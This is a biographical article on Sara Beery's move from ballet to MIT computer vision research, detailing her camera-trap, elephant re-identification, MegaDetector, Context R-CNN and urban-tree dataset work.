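# Sara Beery: from professional ballet to AI research at MIT

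## Ballet, Seattle University and a first project on snow leopards

Sara Beery, whose first career was in ballet, is a computer vision researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Computer vision researchers build programs that extract information from images and video, and Beery uses computer vision to monitor wildlife and forests. According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, she has been an assistant professor in MIT's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science since 2023, the year she finished her doctorate at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech).

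### From the Atlanta Ballet to engineering

Beery started ballet at 4 and was training rigorously by 11 or 12, she told the environmental news site Mongabay in 2021. In Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech*, she said she trained five hours a day from the age of 12. At 16 she moved alone from Seattle to Georgia for her first professional job, with the Atlanta Ballet. She later danced in San Francisco and New York, and retired at 22, which is early even for a dancer. In the 2018 Microsoft Research podcast episode *Internships Ahoy! with Kirsten Bray, Wei Dai and Sara Beery*, she said she stopped that early largely because she already had another career in mind.

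Beery became interested in engineering through research seminars that she attended for the free food. Young dancers in Atlanta earned little, and she lived in Home Park, a cheap neighborhood full of students from the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), where flyers on telephone poles advertised the seminars. She pretended to be a student to get the food, and then had to stay for the talk. Until then, she told Caltech Magazine, "I thought engineers drove trains", and she had assumed that computer science was for boys who liked video games. At the seminars she came to see engineering as a way to work on problems she already cared about, such as climate change and the loss of species. By the time she stopped dancing, she planned to become a green energy engineer.

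Beery told Mongabay that dancers fail all the time, and that ballet taught her to treat each failure as a lesson for the next attempt. This is useful in research, where things break and experiments go wrong. Working as an artist also taught her to communicate with many different kinds of people, a skill she thinks scientists should get more training in. She does not consider research harder than ballet. She said on the Microsoft podcast in 2018 that work at Caltech could be "insanely difficult", but that she no longer woke up in pain every day.

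Beery enrolled at Seattle University in 2012 to study electrical engineering. She had hated mathematics growing up and believed she was bad at it, even though she had taken calculus in high school and graduated early. Encouraging teachers changed her mind, and she added a second degree in mathematics. Bender (2024) reports in *Participatory AI highlights paths to sustainability* that Beery also found it easier to love the math behind technology once she thought of technology as a force for social benefit. She graduated in 2016 with bachelor's degrees in electrical engineering and mathematics and a minor in computer science.

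Her early jobs were in conventional engineering. In 2014 she interned at the machinery maker John Deere in Des Moines, where she designed electronic hardware, and she returned in 2015 for a placement in machine automation. In 2016 she was a research intern at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. She is one of six inventors on a 2016 patent application for a way to track a blade.

Beery gave up her green energy plan after she started doing research. She had wanted to find out what research was, and the chair of her department, Agnieszka Miguel, put her on a project with Panthera, a wild cat conservation nonprofit, to recognize individual snow leopards in photographs. Beery had never heard of computer vision before then. She joined the project in her first year and stayed until she graduated, and she told Mongabay that the creativity of the work felt like a return to her artistic roots.

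### The problem with the photographs

Snow leopards range over more than 2 million square kilometers in 12 countries of Central Asia, and people rarely see them. In 2003, scientists estimated the wild population at between 4,500 and 7,350, though later surveys often found more cats than expected. Biologists study them with camera traps, which are left in the field and take pictures when they detect motion or heat. A passing leopard will trigger the camera, but so will an ibex, a fox, a sudden change in the weather or a bush moving in the wind.

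Panthera supplied the Seattle group with images from the Tost Mountains in Mongolia's South Gobi, taken from 2009 to 2011 at 40 or 41 locations a year. The cameras took a burst of five photos at each trigger and produced from 11,000 to more than 27,000 files a year. Field staff mailed the memory cards to researchers, who went through the pictures by hand. Two biologists had to make each identification to guard against mistakes, which slowed the work further, Miguel told IEEE Women in Engineering Magazine (2020).

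A program that takes over this sorting has to do several jobs. Detection finds where an object is in an image, for instance by marking an animal that blends into a gray hillside. Classification identifies the image or object, for example as a snow leopard rather than an ibex. Re-identification recognizes the same individual animal in different images. Biologists can do this with snow leopards because each coat has its own pattern of spots. Without re-identification, a cat that walks past a camera in March and again in April could be counted twice.

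Wildlife photographs also pose two problems that Beery has worked on ever since. One is domain shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, which often lowers its accuracy. A program tuned on photographs from the rocky slopes of Tost might do badly on photographs of grassland. Domain shift can also happen over time. Beery told Bender that in the East African parks where she now has cameras, models trained one year do not work the next. The other problem is long-tailed data, in which a few categories have many examples and most have very few. If a camera records thousands of frames of ibex and a few dozen of snow leopards, a program trained on them has few examples of the animal the biologists care about most.

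### Finding what moved

The group's first paper was only about detection. *Finding areas of motion in camera trap images* (Miguel, Beery and colleagues, 2016), which appeared at the IEEE International Conference on Image Processing, presented a way to locate the moving parts of each photo. Miguel and Beery wrote it with the student researchers Erica Flores and Loren Klemesrud and Panthera's snow leopard program manager, Rana Bayrakcismith. The method starts from the idea that an animal moves against a still hillside, so if you have a picture of the empty scene, you can compare each photo with it and look for differences.

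This is harder outdoors than with an indoor security camera, because sun, rain and wind also change the scene. The animals are also very well camouflaged, and many of the images are grayscale. Beery's final report for a university research fellowship, *Orientation Invariant Autonomous Recognition of Individual Snow Leopards* (2016), described how the method deals with these problems.

The program first sorts the photos from one location into sets taken under similar conditions. It groups daytime photos taken within 90 seconds of each other, unless the camera changed its exposure or light sensitivity in between. It groups night photos by camera settings alone. Each set holds 3 to 30 images.

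For each set, the program then builds a picture of the empty scene by taking the median brightness of each pixel across all the images. If a leopard covers a pixel in 3 photos out of 10, the median is still close to the brightness of the rock behind it. The method can fail when an animal lingers, because it may cover the same pixel in half the photos or more. One background in Beery's report, computed from 10 daytime images, still shows a faint outline of the animal.

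Subtracting the background from the photo pixel by pixel gave noisy results with large pieces of the animal missing, so the group compared small regions instead. They used an existing algorithm called SLICO to divide each photo into 10,000 "superpixels", compact clusters of about 130 neighboring pixels with similar color. Using so many superpixels was slow, but Beery found that it made the final outlines more accurate.

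Two measurements do most of the work of deciding whether a superpixel has changed. Write S for the set of pixels in the superpixel, |S| for how many there are, B(p) for the brightness of the background at pixel p, and I(p) for the brightness of the photo there. The mean of differences (MoD) and the difference of means (DoM) are:

MoD = (1/|S|) × Σ |B(p) − I(p)|

DoM = (1/|S|) × |Σ B(p) − Σ I(p)|

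MoD and DoM look similar but detect different changes. Suppose a superpixel has two pixels, with brightness 100 and 50 in the background and 50 and 100 in the photo. MoD is 50, but DoM is zero because the average brightness is the same. MoD can therefore detect spotted fur in front of mottled rock of the same overall brightness, which DoM would miss. But random speckle also raises MoD, while it largely cancels out in DoM.

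The program can use these numbers in three ways. The simplest is to count a region as motion if either measurement exceeds its threshold. (DoM can never be larger than MoD, so the DoM test makes a difference only if its threshold is lower.) The second is k-means clustering, a standard algorithm that here splits the superpixels into two groups with measurements as similar as possible within each group. The program treats one group as motion and the other as background. For night images, the clustering also uses the mean, median and range of brightness within each superpixel. The third, fuzzy k-means, gives each superpixel a degree of membership in both groups, treats the group with the larger total membership as background, and then applies a threshold.

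The program runs all three and picks the best result using a rule of thumb that a good result should contain a few smooth shapes and little noise. It then fills holes and deletes objects smaller than five superpixels. This leaves a mask in which each shape is meant to correspond to one animal. The cleanup would also delete an animal far enough from the camera to appear that small.

No single option worked best on every image. Thresholding did best on the example images of birds and ibex, fuzzy k-means on a snow leopard by day, and ordinary k-means on a snow leopard at night. In *Finding Areas of Motion Using Camera-Trap Photos*, a poster on the same work, Beery and Miguel concluded that combining the three made the results robust to changes in weather and time of day. The evidence for this is thin, because both the poster and Beery's report show only a few example images and don't count how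 many animals the method found or missed across the collection. In *Snow Leopard Identification Using Digital Image Processing*, Miguel was more cautious about an earlier version that used only plain blocks of pixels and thresholds, calling it "reasonably successful" and leaving robustness to changing light for future work. The thresholds also made the method harder to use elsewhere, because the group had to correct for a simple form of domain shift by hand, finding new thresholds by trial for each data set.

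### From a moving shape to a particular cat

Finding motion was meant to be the first stage, and Beery worked on the later stages for her fellowship. To decide whether a moving shape was a snow leopard, she and her colleagues trained a spot detector on nearly 3,000 examples. It used the Viola-Jones method, which slides simple light-and-dark templates over an image at different scales. The detector failed on rotated spots unless its training examples included similar ones, and it often mistook the shadows around rocks for spots. To reduce these false detections, the group counted only spots inside the areas of motion found in the first stage. A similar detector looked for the reflection of the camera flash in a cat's eyes at night. The spot count, the eye count and some measures of texture then went into a support vector machine, an algorithm that learns a boundary between two classes from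 labeled examples.

In February 2016, this step recognized snow leopards around 70% of the time, according to Beery's *CEJS Mid-Year Report* (2016). She called the result promising but gave no figure for false alarms, so it is hard to tell how much sorting the step would have saved a biologist. Four months later, she still listed it among the things that needed improvement.

Beery borrowed a method from astronomy for re-identification. In 1986 Edward Groth published an algorithm for matching star patterns between images taken at different scales and angles, and other researchers had since used it to identify whale sharks by their spots. The algorithm treats each spot as a point and considers every triangle the points can form. For each triangle it records the ratio of the longest side to the shortest and the cosine of the angle between them. Enlarging or rotating the picture changes neither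 number, so the same three spots should give the same values in different photos.

Thirty spots form 4,060 triangles, and some will match by accident. The algorithm removes these false matches by comparing sizes. If two photos show the same pattern, the perimeters of every correctly matched pair of triangles differ by the same factor, so the algorithm discards pairs that are far from the average and repeats until there are none left to discard. Each remaining triangle counts as a vote for the spots at its corners. If no spot gets more than one vote, the patterns do not match.

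Snow leopards have fewer spots than whale sharks, and the spots are irregular. Beery tried to make use of the irregularity by comparing the shape of each spot as well as its position. Her program thinned a spot to a single line, fitted a curve to the line, and assigned the spot to a family of similar curves. She planned to accept a match only if the paired spots were also of the same type. When she wrote her final report, she had not yet joined the two parts.

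The largest difficulty was that a leopard's fur stretches and skews as the animal walks. Enlarging or rotating a triangle preserves its proportions, but stretching it changes them. Beery had no solution to this when she left for Caltech in 2016, and she passed the problem on to Miguel and her future students, who were still working on algorithms to sort the images and identify the cats in 2020.

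## The Caltech PhD with Pietro Perona

Beery entered Caltech's PhD program in Computing and Mathematical Sciences in 2016 and joined the Computational Vision Lab of Pietro Perona, a professor of electrical engineering. Perona already worked on wildlife, and his group had helped develop iNaturalist, an app where volunteers share photographs of plants and animals. In a joint Caltech Q&A with Beery, Perona argued that ecologists need data on more species and places than people can collect and analyze by hand.

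Beery's doctorate can be listed under 2022 or 2023. She defended her thesis, *Where the Wild Things Are*, on May 20, 2022, but its title page and Caltech's record give the year as 2023. The thesis includes a figure from August 2022, so she was evidently still revising it after the defense. Yisong Yue chaired the committee, and the other members were Perona, Katie Bouman and Serge Belongie. In her acknowledgments, Beery thanks Yue, Bouman and Belongie for seeing that she could be a professor when she could not see it herself.

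### Testing models on unfamiliar cameras

Beery's first project at Caltech was to build species classifiers for biologists at the US Geological Survey and the National Park Service in Southern California. The first results were nearly perfect, she told Mongabay, and other researchers were announcing around then that machine learning had solved the problem. But researchers had been testing their models on photos from the same cameras they trained on, and the biologists wanted a program that would work on any new camera they put out.

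That kind of test can hide a serious flaw. A camera trap stays in one spot, so its photos all have nearly the same background. Suppose one camera records mostly bobcats and another mostly coyotes. A model can then get most of its answers right by telling the two backgrounds apart, even on new photos from those cameras. But recognizing those backgrounds won't help it identify animals at a third camera.

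Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured how much this matters in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery's first paper as a graduate student. Grant Van Horn, a colleague at Caltech, had mentored her when she arrived. The three researchers picked 20 camera locations at random from a larger collection in the American Southwest, which gave them 57,868 images. Each image had one of 15 animal labels, such as "coyote" or "bird", or was marked as empty. Because the cameras were all in one region, the animals and plants were much the same from camera to camera, while the backgrounds changed.

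They trained their models at 10 of the locations, kept nine others for testing, and used the last one for tuning. At the 10 training locations, they used photos from even days for training and those from odd days for testing. They alternated days because splitting the photos at a single date would have put different seasons in the two sets, and changes in vegetation and wildlife would have skewed the comparison.

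The classifier was Inception-v3, a standard neural network already trained on a large collection of general photographs. The researchers ran it on whole images and on crops of just the animal, made from boxes that online workers had drawn. The table gives the share of non-empty images the classifier got wrong.

| What the classifier saw | Error at familiar cameras | Error at new cameras | Relative increase |
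|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% | 115% |
| Cropped animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 140% |
| Cropped animal, best frame of each burst | 5.52% | 12.06% | 118% |

The last row counts a burst of photos as correct if the classifier got any one of them right. This understates the error in practice, because nobody in the field would know which classification to trust. Even by this measure, the error rate more than doubled at new cameras.

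Cropping removes most of the background and cuts the gap from about 22 percentage points to 11, so background probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differ between locations, and the experiment did not separate their effects.

Beery and colleagues found a similar mix of species in the two test sets, so an unusual set of animals at the new cameras probably did not cause the drop. More photos from the same places helped only a little. Accuracy on cropped animals at new cameras was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images from each location, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. The researchers estimated that a classifier needed about 10,000 examples of an animal to do as well at new cameras as it did at familiar ones with 500. They also adapted a published technique for making a model ignore where a photo came from, but it did not help.

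Detection performance fell much less. On single photos, the detectors' score for locating animals fell from about 77% at familiar cameras to between 70% and 71% at new ones. Using the most confident result from a burst, they scored about 85% at both. Learning what an animal looks like in general seems to be easier than learning what separates a bobcat from a house cat. This result led Beery to MegaDetector, the animal detector she later built with Microsoft.

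In 2021 Beery told Mongabay that accuracy had fallen from 95% to 60%, a larger drop than the one in the paper. The paper reports numbers close to both, but from different experiments. On whole images, accuracy fell from 81% at familiar cameras to 59% at new ones. The only classification figure near 95% is for cropped animals with the best frame of each burst, where accuracy fell only to 88%. She may have been thinking of her earlier, nearly perfect results. Schneider and colleagues found a drop closer to the one she described. Their best model's accuracy on Canadian wildlife fell from 95.6% at training locations to 68.7% at new ones, as Fergus recounts in *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026).

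### iWildCam and WILDS

Beery turned the camera test into a benchmark, a shared dataset and scoring rule that researchers use to compare methods. She did this through iWildCam, an annual competition at a workshop on fine-grained image recognition. *The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset* (Beery, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2019) describes the first edition. Oisin Mac Aodha was then at Caltech, and Beery calls him her "wise sage on the mountain" in her thesis.

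The first task was to say whether a photo contained an animal. The dataset had 292,732 images from 143 locations, of which 70 were for training and 68 for testing. The organizers' own model was right 74.1% of the time at the test locations. Ten teams entered, and the winner, Stefan Schneider, reached 93.4% by combining five networks that processed the photos at different sizes. Since the organizers estimated that up to 5% of the labels were wrong, there was little room for improvement. This fits the finding that detecting an animal carries over to new places more easily than identifying its species.

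Later editions of the competition were harder. In 2019 the organizers added photos from Idaho and asked teams to identify species, including some missing from the training data. In 2020 they covered a larger area and supplied satellite data for the camera sites. The 2021 task was to count the animals of each species. *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (Beery, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) describes data from 414 locations in 12 countries, again with separate locations for training and testing. More than 500 teams had taken part in the competitions by the time Beery finished her thesis.

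The test reached a wider audience through WILDS, a benchmark led by Pang Wei Koh and Shiori Sagawa at Stanford, with Beery as one of many co-authors. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) brings together 10 datasets that test how well models handle domain shift. One tests whether a model can find tumors in tissue from a new hospital, and another tests whether it can complete code from new projects. The wildlife dataset is a version of iWildCam.

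In the 2018 experiment, Beery, Van Horn and Perona had trained on only 10 locations and expected the gap to narrow with many more. The WILDS version has images from 323 cameras, and the gap was still large. A standard model scored 47.0 at familiar cameras and 31.0 at new ones on macro F1, a scale of 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed animals and wrong labels and gives each species equal weight. Existing methods for handling domain shift did not close the gap. However, WILDS can't be used to estimate how often domain shift causes trouble, because its creators chose datasets where performance dropped and left out others where it did not.

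By 2026, much larger models were doing well at many new cameras, but far from all of them. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested BioCLIP 2, which can classify more than 800,000 species, at 546 camera traps. The model was given the list of species expected at each camera but no further training. Its accuracy was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162 others, so a biologist still cannot assume that a good model will work at a given site. These results don't give a new value for the gap between familiar and unfamiliar cameras, because they don't compare the two directly.

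Jeon and colleagues also found that retraining a model on a camera's own photos can make it less accurate. When they retrained the model in the ordinary way on each camera's earlier photos and tested it on later ones, average accuracy across 20 cameras fell from 75.8% to 53.2%, because some species had few examples and the animals and scenery kept changing. Training methods better suited to scarce, uneven data raised the average to 82.2%.

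### From zebras to elephants in Kenya

While these tests were spreading, Beery was also learning what happens to such tools outside the lab. She had noticed that researchers kept publishing promising conservation projects that conservationists did not use, and she wanted to know why. Tanya Berger-Wolf, a computer scientist who works on identifying individual animals, helped her set up her first fieldwork in Kenya.

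Beery placed 100 camera traps at the Mpala Research Centre in Laikipia as part of a 2020 count of Grevy's zebras. The aim was to compare identifying zebras from camera-trap photos with doing so from photos taken by people. The hardest part was moving the data. Mpala's internet connection was too slow, so the plan was to take the hard drives to a company in town with better bandwidth. But the company calculated that uploading a single drive would take six months, so Beery shipped the drives to Caltech in boxes.

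On the same trip she visited the Mara Elephant Project, which protects elephants in southwestern Kenya, and met its director of research, Jake Wall. The project had been tracking elephants with GPS collars, which Beery said cost $15,000 to $20,000 per animal. The alternative was to recognize elephants by sight, but that usually depends on one or two experts who have spent years learning a population, and the project had none.

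The result was ElephantBook, a human-in-the-loop system, in which people supply or check part of the answer and the model does the rest. Peter Kulits, a student Beery mentored at Caltech, was the lead author of the paper, *ElephantBook* (Kulits, Wall and colleagues, 2021). His co-authors included Anka Bedetti and Michelle Henley of Elephants Alive, a South African nonprofit that had developed a short code for describing elephants.

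Rangers photograph a group of elephants from several angles and upload the pictures. A person then draws a box around each elephant and gives every picture of the same animal the same number. This is much easier than recognizing an elephant months later, and the system then has to search for a match only once per elephant instead of once per photo.

Next, a person fills in the code from Elephants Alive, called SEEK (System for Elephant Ear-pattern Knowledge). It records the elephant's sex, age and tusks, the type and position of tears and holes in each ear, and any extreme feature such as a missing tail. To compare two elephants, the program gives each item a distance of 0 if the codes match, 1 if they differ and 0.6 if either is marked "don't know". Age has a weight of only 0.4 because people often misjudge it. The SEEK score is the average of these distances.

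Meanwhile, a detector finds the ears, and an algorithm called CurvRank traces their edges. Other researchers originally designed CurvRank for whale and dolphin flukes and fins. It slides circles of several sizes along the edge and measures how much of each circle falls on either side. A straight edge cuts a circle in half, while a notch or a bulge changes the proportions, so the measurements describe the shape of the ear. CurvRank works well on sharp photos but badly on blurry ones, where the edge is hard to find.

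The program multiplies the CurvRank score by 0.1 and subtracts it from the SEEK score, so a good match on either one moves an elephant up the list. A ranger then looks through the most likely candidates and decides whether any of them is the same animal, since the elephant could be new to the database.

To test the matching, seven undergraduates with no elephant expertise coded photos from another organization's collection. The codes generally did better than the ear contours, and combining the two worked best. With two earlier sightings of an elephant in the database, the right animal was among the top 5 candidates 66.7% of the time and among the top 15 92.9% of the time. These figures are weak evidence of performance in the Mara itself, because the students' test involved fewer than 80 elephants, and finding the right one in a list of 15 is much easier with so few to choose from. Kulits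 and colleagues expected more sightings of each elephant to help but more elephants to make the task harder.

The Mara Elephant Project began using ElephantBook in January 2021 and later hired four research assistants to work on it full time. By the time of the paper, the team had logged 251 sightings of individual elephants and processed 10,462 images. Training took a week. Even novices found it fairly easy to draw the boxes. The system reduced the need for experts but didn't remove it, because the SEEK codes were difficult, especially the age category, which takes considerable expertise.

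Beery's thesis puts the number of elephants the system could identify at more than 1,000. The most recent census in the paper counted 2,493 elephants in the greater Mara, so this would be a large part of the population if most of them live there. (Beery gave Mongabay a figure of about 8,000, which is closer to the paper's estimate for the connected population that extends south into the Serengeti.)

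Beery had several reasons for keeping people involved in identifying the elephants. AI is fast, she told Mongabay, but it makes mistakes when it has few examples or when things change, and both happen with elephant populations. Elephants are born, die and pass through, and a single large tear can change the outline of an ear. People can learn to recognize a new elephant from a few pictures. The SEEK code also helps, because a tear in one ear doesn't change the elephant's sex, tusks or other ear. Because a person checks every match, the project team can trust the database it is building.

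She also thought that people and the model would improve each other. None of the rangers on the monitoring team started as elephant experts, but the system repeatedly showed them the features that distinguish one elephant from another, and their labels gave the model more training data. This is plausible, but the published tests measured matching accuracy and did not track whether the rangers or the model improved over time.

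### Public photos and the risk of poaching

Sharing camera-trap photos helps researchers check each other's results and train better models, and all of Beery's benchmarks depend on it. But it could also help poachers, so ecologists often protect sensitive species by publishing only an approximate location for each camera. In *Can poachers find animals from public camera trap images?* (2021), Beery and Elizabeth Bondi, then at Harvard, asked whether this is enough.

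Beery and Bondi concluded that hiding a camera's coordinates may protect animals less than ecologists had believed, because the photos themselves can reveal something about where the camera is. The study was a small demonstration at one site and did not look at whether poachers use such photos. Beery and Bondi asked computer vision researchers to find ways to remove the revealing information while keeping what ecologists need, but did not argue for keeping the images private.

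### Fellowships and prizes

Beery had already won several scholarships at Seattle University and an honorable mention in the 2015 Mathematical Contest in Modeling. A National Science Foundation Graduate Research Fellowship worth $138,000 supported her at Caltech from 2016 to 2020, according to her *Curriculum Vitae*. For 2020–21 she held an Amazon AI4Science Fellowship and a PIMCO Fellowship in Data Science.

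In 2021, Caltech's Resnick Sustainability Institute made Beery a graduate scholar, and the University of Chicago named her a Rising Star in Data Science. She also received two Caltech awards that year for work on diversity, equity and inclusion. In 2022, the year of her defense, Caltech awarded her the Amori Doctoral Prize for an outstanding thesis in Computing and Mathematical Sciences.

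## Tools built with Microsoft and Google

While she was at Caltech, Beery was a research intern at Microsoft Research in Redmond, Washington, in 2018 and a student researcher at Google Research from 2019 to 2022, according to her CV. She was then a visiting faculty researcher at Google until 2023.

### MegaDetector

At Microsoft, Beery worked with Dan Morris of AI for Earth, the company's environmental program. Because detectors had held up better than species classifiers in her Caltech experiments, she and Morris tried to build one that would find any animal anywhere in the world. They called it MegaDetector. Siyu Yang, also of AI for Earth, wrote the paper on it with them. In her thesis, Beery thanks Morris and Yang for making the tool accessible to camera-trap users.

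Software that detects animals without identifying their species is already useful, because most camera-trap photos contain no animal. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) put the empty share at about 70% in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*. Beery told Mongabay that her 100 cameras in Kenya took 18 million images in two years. With that many images, removing only the empty ones can save a great deal of work.

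Finding animals transfers to new places better than naming them, likely for a few reasons. A classifier has to choose from a fixed list of species, so if its list covers only the animals of California, it will label a wildebeest in Tanzania as some other animal. A detector with a single "animal" category only has to recognize the wildebeest as an animal, and its head, legs and fur resemble those of many animals in the training data. The single category also helps when some species have far fewer photos than others, since 20 photos of a rare antelope are pooled with thousands of photos of deer. A detector also has less chance to rely on the background, because people draw boxes around the animals in its training images. In a 2020 talk, *Improving Computer Vision for Camera Traps*, Beery summarized the result for detectors that ignore species: "Class-agnostic detectors generalize best."

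The training data came from many organizations that kept their records in different ways. They uploaded images or mailed hard drives, and the team converted each collection to one standard format, with a file listing where each image is stored and its labels. Beery told Mongabay that the "mega" in the detector's name was a tongue-in-cheek reference to this effort to get everyone working together. If the detector did badly on a new partner's images, people could draw boxes on a small sample for further training. The team would then normally add those boxes to the training data for the next general version.

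Beery, Morris and Yang proposed using a second model to identify species. For each project, this classifier would be trained on the animals that MegaDetector had cropped from images, using the organization's species labels. It needs to cover only the local species, and the crops contain very little background for it to memorize.

The team tested the detector on 4.8 million photos from six regions of Idaho, where the Department of Fish and Game was five years behind on its images. Sixteen machines processed the photos in under three days. The project's owner at the department estimated that staff could skip about 80% of the images because the detector had made no confident detections in them. That share was high partly because so many of Idaho's images were empty, and the paper gives no count of the animals missed in the skipped images.

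The detector did well on snowy scenes, although none of its camera-trap training images had snow. It also found animals in dark photos that reviewers would have missed unless they brightened the images. Its main fault was marking rocks and branches as animals. Rocks don't move, so the team added a step that deletes detections repeated in the same position across many consecutive frames.

Beery told Mongabay that by 2021, partners reported spending 50% to 80% less time labeling images. These are the partners' own estimates, and the time saved will depend on how many of a project's images are empty.

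### MegaDetector in 2025 and 2026

Two groups now maintain MegaDetector. Morris left Microsoft and works at Google Research, but he still develops a community version, which Microsoft calls a valuable resource on its *MegaDetector* page. His latest release, from July 2025, is numbered v1000. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab develops the other version and announced its current generation in *MegaDetector V6 and Pytorch-Wildlife V1.1.0* (2024). The two lines split after version 5, so v1000 is not a successor to V6.

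The two groups give different advice about small models. Microsoft's most compact V6 model has 2.3 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), against 139.9 million in version 5, and can run on a laptop or a device in the field. According to Microsoft's guide, it finds 76.8% of animals (its recall), compared with 82.9% for the best V6 model. In his MegaDetector user guide, Morris advises nearly everyone to use a large model, because people lose more time to a small model's extra mistakes than the computer saves. An ordinary laptop can process 30,000 to 50,000 images a day with the large model, which is enough for many projects. At that rate, 18 million images from Kenya would take about a year or more, compared with roughly 18 to 60 days on a dedicated graphics processor.

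Microsoft counts more than 80 organizations that use MegaDetector, including Parks Canada, the Australian Wildlife Conservancy and the Wildlife Institute of India. The true number is probably higher, because anyone can download the model without telling its developers, and Morris's MegaDetector repository lists only groups that gave permission or had already made their use public. *GreenCrossingAI* (2025), a paper on a camera-trap system for environmental research groups, calls MegaDetector the industry standard for detecting animals in these images.

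Many ecologists look through the results in a separate photo-review program. Others sort their images into folders of probable animals and probable blanks, then carry on as before, according to the MegaDetector introduction for new users. MegaDetector gives each detection a confidence score from 0 to 1, and the user sets the minimum score that counts. A lower threshold misses fewer animals but wrongly flags more branches and shadows.

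Results from outside tests of its accuracy vary widely. The user guide cites one evaluation of version 5 that found a recall of 99.2%, with about 97% of detections correct. Another found a recall of 91.5%. When a group in Vietnam tested version 4, the filter removed 64% of the images but found only 63% of the animals, which would be a serious loss for studies of rare species. In the guide, Morris tells users not to trust anyone else's numbers and to try the model on their own images first.

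MegaDetector performs poorly on reptiles, animals on the surface of water and images from cameras pointed straight down at small animals. Identifying species still requires another program, such as SpeciesNet, a Google classifier that covers about 2,000 species. Google made SpeciesNet open-source in 2025, and more people than ever were using it a year later, according to *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026).

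MegaDetector also processes each photo separately. If caribou on the horizon look like dots in every image, it will probably miss them, even if a person flipping through the series would notice the dots moving.

### Context R-CNN

Beery's first large project at Google was a detector that uses other photos from the same camera. She built it with Jonathan Huang, a research scientist there, and colleagues Guanhang Wu, Vivek Rathod and Ronny Votel. Huang is the last author on both the paper on the detector and the later one about city trees. The two papers became chapters 7 and 8 of Beery's thesis. In her acknowledgments, she writes that she thinks of Huang as "a second academic advisor", and thanks him for his guidance and friendship over three years of research together.

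The idea came from watching how experts label photos. When a photo is too blurred or dark for them to identify the animal, they look at the camera's other photos. *Leveraging Temporal Context for Object Detection* (Beery and Huang, 2020) gives the example of a foggy morning in the Serengeti, with faint shapes along the crest of a hill. One image is barely enough to tell that the shapes are animals. But other photos from that month show herds of wildebeest of the same size and shape grazing there at certain times of day.

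Ordinary video methods don't suit this problem well because they are designed for many frames per second. Camera traps often take one frame per second at most, then nothing until the next trigger. *Context R-CNN* (2019) describes a method that can handle these gaps by adding a memory to Faster R-CNN, a standard detector that proposes regions that might contain an object, then classifies each one.

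The method first runs a network over the camera's images, covering up to a month or more, and stores the features it extracts in a memory bank. Features are lists of numbers that summarize what an object looks like. The bank also records when and where in the frame each object appeared. The images don't need labels, so the method can build a memory for a camera that was not in the training data.

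When the detector processes a new image, it proposes regions as usual. It then compares each region with every entry in the memory, using a technique called attention, which gives more weight to more relevant entries. In simplified form, if x stands for the features of the region, mⱼ for those of memory entry j, and sⱼ for how well the two match, then:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

x′ = x + Σⱼ wⱼmⱼ

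The first line turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. The second takes a weighted average of the memory and adds it to the region's own features. The detector then classifies x′ instead of x.

Suppose the region is a blurred shape in the fog, and the memory has three entries: a clear wildebeest on the same hill (score 3), a wildebeest farther away (2) and a rock (−1). The weights are about 72%, 27% and 1%, so nearly everything the method adds to the blurred shape comes from wildebeest. This makes "wildebeest" a more likely answer. If nothing in the memory were relevant, the detector would have to rely mostly on the image.

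The memory can also help the detector ignore background objects. In her 2020 talk, Beery showed rocks that had not moved in a month, a sign that they were probably not animals. MegaDetector needed a separate rule to remove such rocks, but Context R-CNN learned to recognize recurring background objects without anyone labeling them.

Beery and her colleagues tested the method on cameras they had not used in training. They measured mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds and names animals correctly with few false alarms. It weights every species equally. On Snapshot Serengeti, a collection from 225 cameras in Tanzania, the single-image detector scored 37.9, a video model scored 44.7, and Context R-CNN scored 55.9. On Caltech's camera-trap photos from the American Southwest, the single-image detector scored 56.8 and Context R-CNN scored 76.3.

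The gains came mainly from difficult images, such as an elephant behind a tree or a vervet monkey leaving the frame. Accuracy also kept improving as the team extended the memory from a minute to a month. This suggests that the method uses animals' habits over days and weeks as well as neighboring frames in a burst.

The detector's memory can also spread mistakes, because a confident misidentification may influence its later decisions at the same camera. The team checked 100 of the model's confident "false positives" in the Serengeti and found that 97 were real animals that the human labelers had missed. The other three were all of the same tree, which the model had labeled a giraffe. The method also helps little at a newly installed camera, since there are few images to consult.

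Google released the code, and in 2020 Beery and Huang were working to add the method to Wildlife Insights, an online platform for camera-trap data. They expected it to work for other fixed sensors too, such as sonar and audio recorders. The team had already found that it improved vehicle detection on traffic cameras in New York.

### Auto Arborist

Beery and Huang then turned to city trees, which cool streets, absorb stormwater and clean the air. To look after them, a city needs to know which trees it has and where they are. Los Angeles spent $2 million and 18 months on a recent tree census, and even cities that can afford one may repeat it only every five to ten years. In *The Auto Arborist Dataset*, Beery, Wu and colleagues (2022) aimed to make tree censuses much cheaper by identifying trees in existing images.

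Earlier datasets for identifying city trees mostly covered one city and its common species, so researchers could not use them to measure domain shift between cities. Auto Arborist covers 2,637,208 trees from 344 genera in 23 cities in the United States and Canada. A genus is the level above species; all maples, for example, belong to one genus. The team labeled the trees by genus because hybrids and subspecies complicate species labels, and because ecologists and city planners told them that a map of genera would be a useful first step.

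The labels came from censuses the cities had already published. The team collected about 5 million records with a location and a genus or species, corrected errors such as swapped latitude and longitude, and matched misspelled names to a single list. They then took an aerial image of a 15-by-15-meter square centered on each tree's coordinates.

Matching street-level photos to the trees was harder. The team looked for Google Street View images taken since the start of 2018, from 2 to 10 meters away from the tree. They used the camera's estimated position and direction to calculate where the base of the tree should appear, and kept only photos where that point was near the horizontal center. Another model checked that a tree took up a significant part of the photo, which removed many trees that had died or been cut down since the census. It also excluded images with people or cyclists, for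 privacy. About half of the records remained, each with one aerial image and one to three street-level images.

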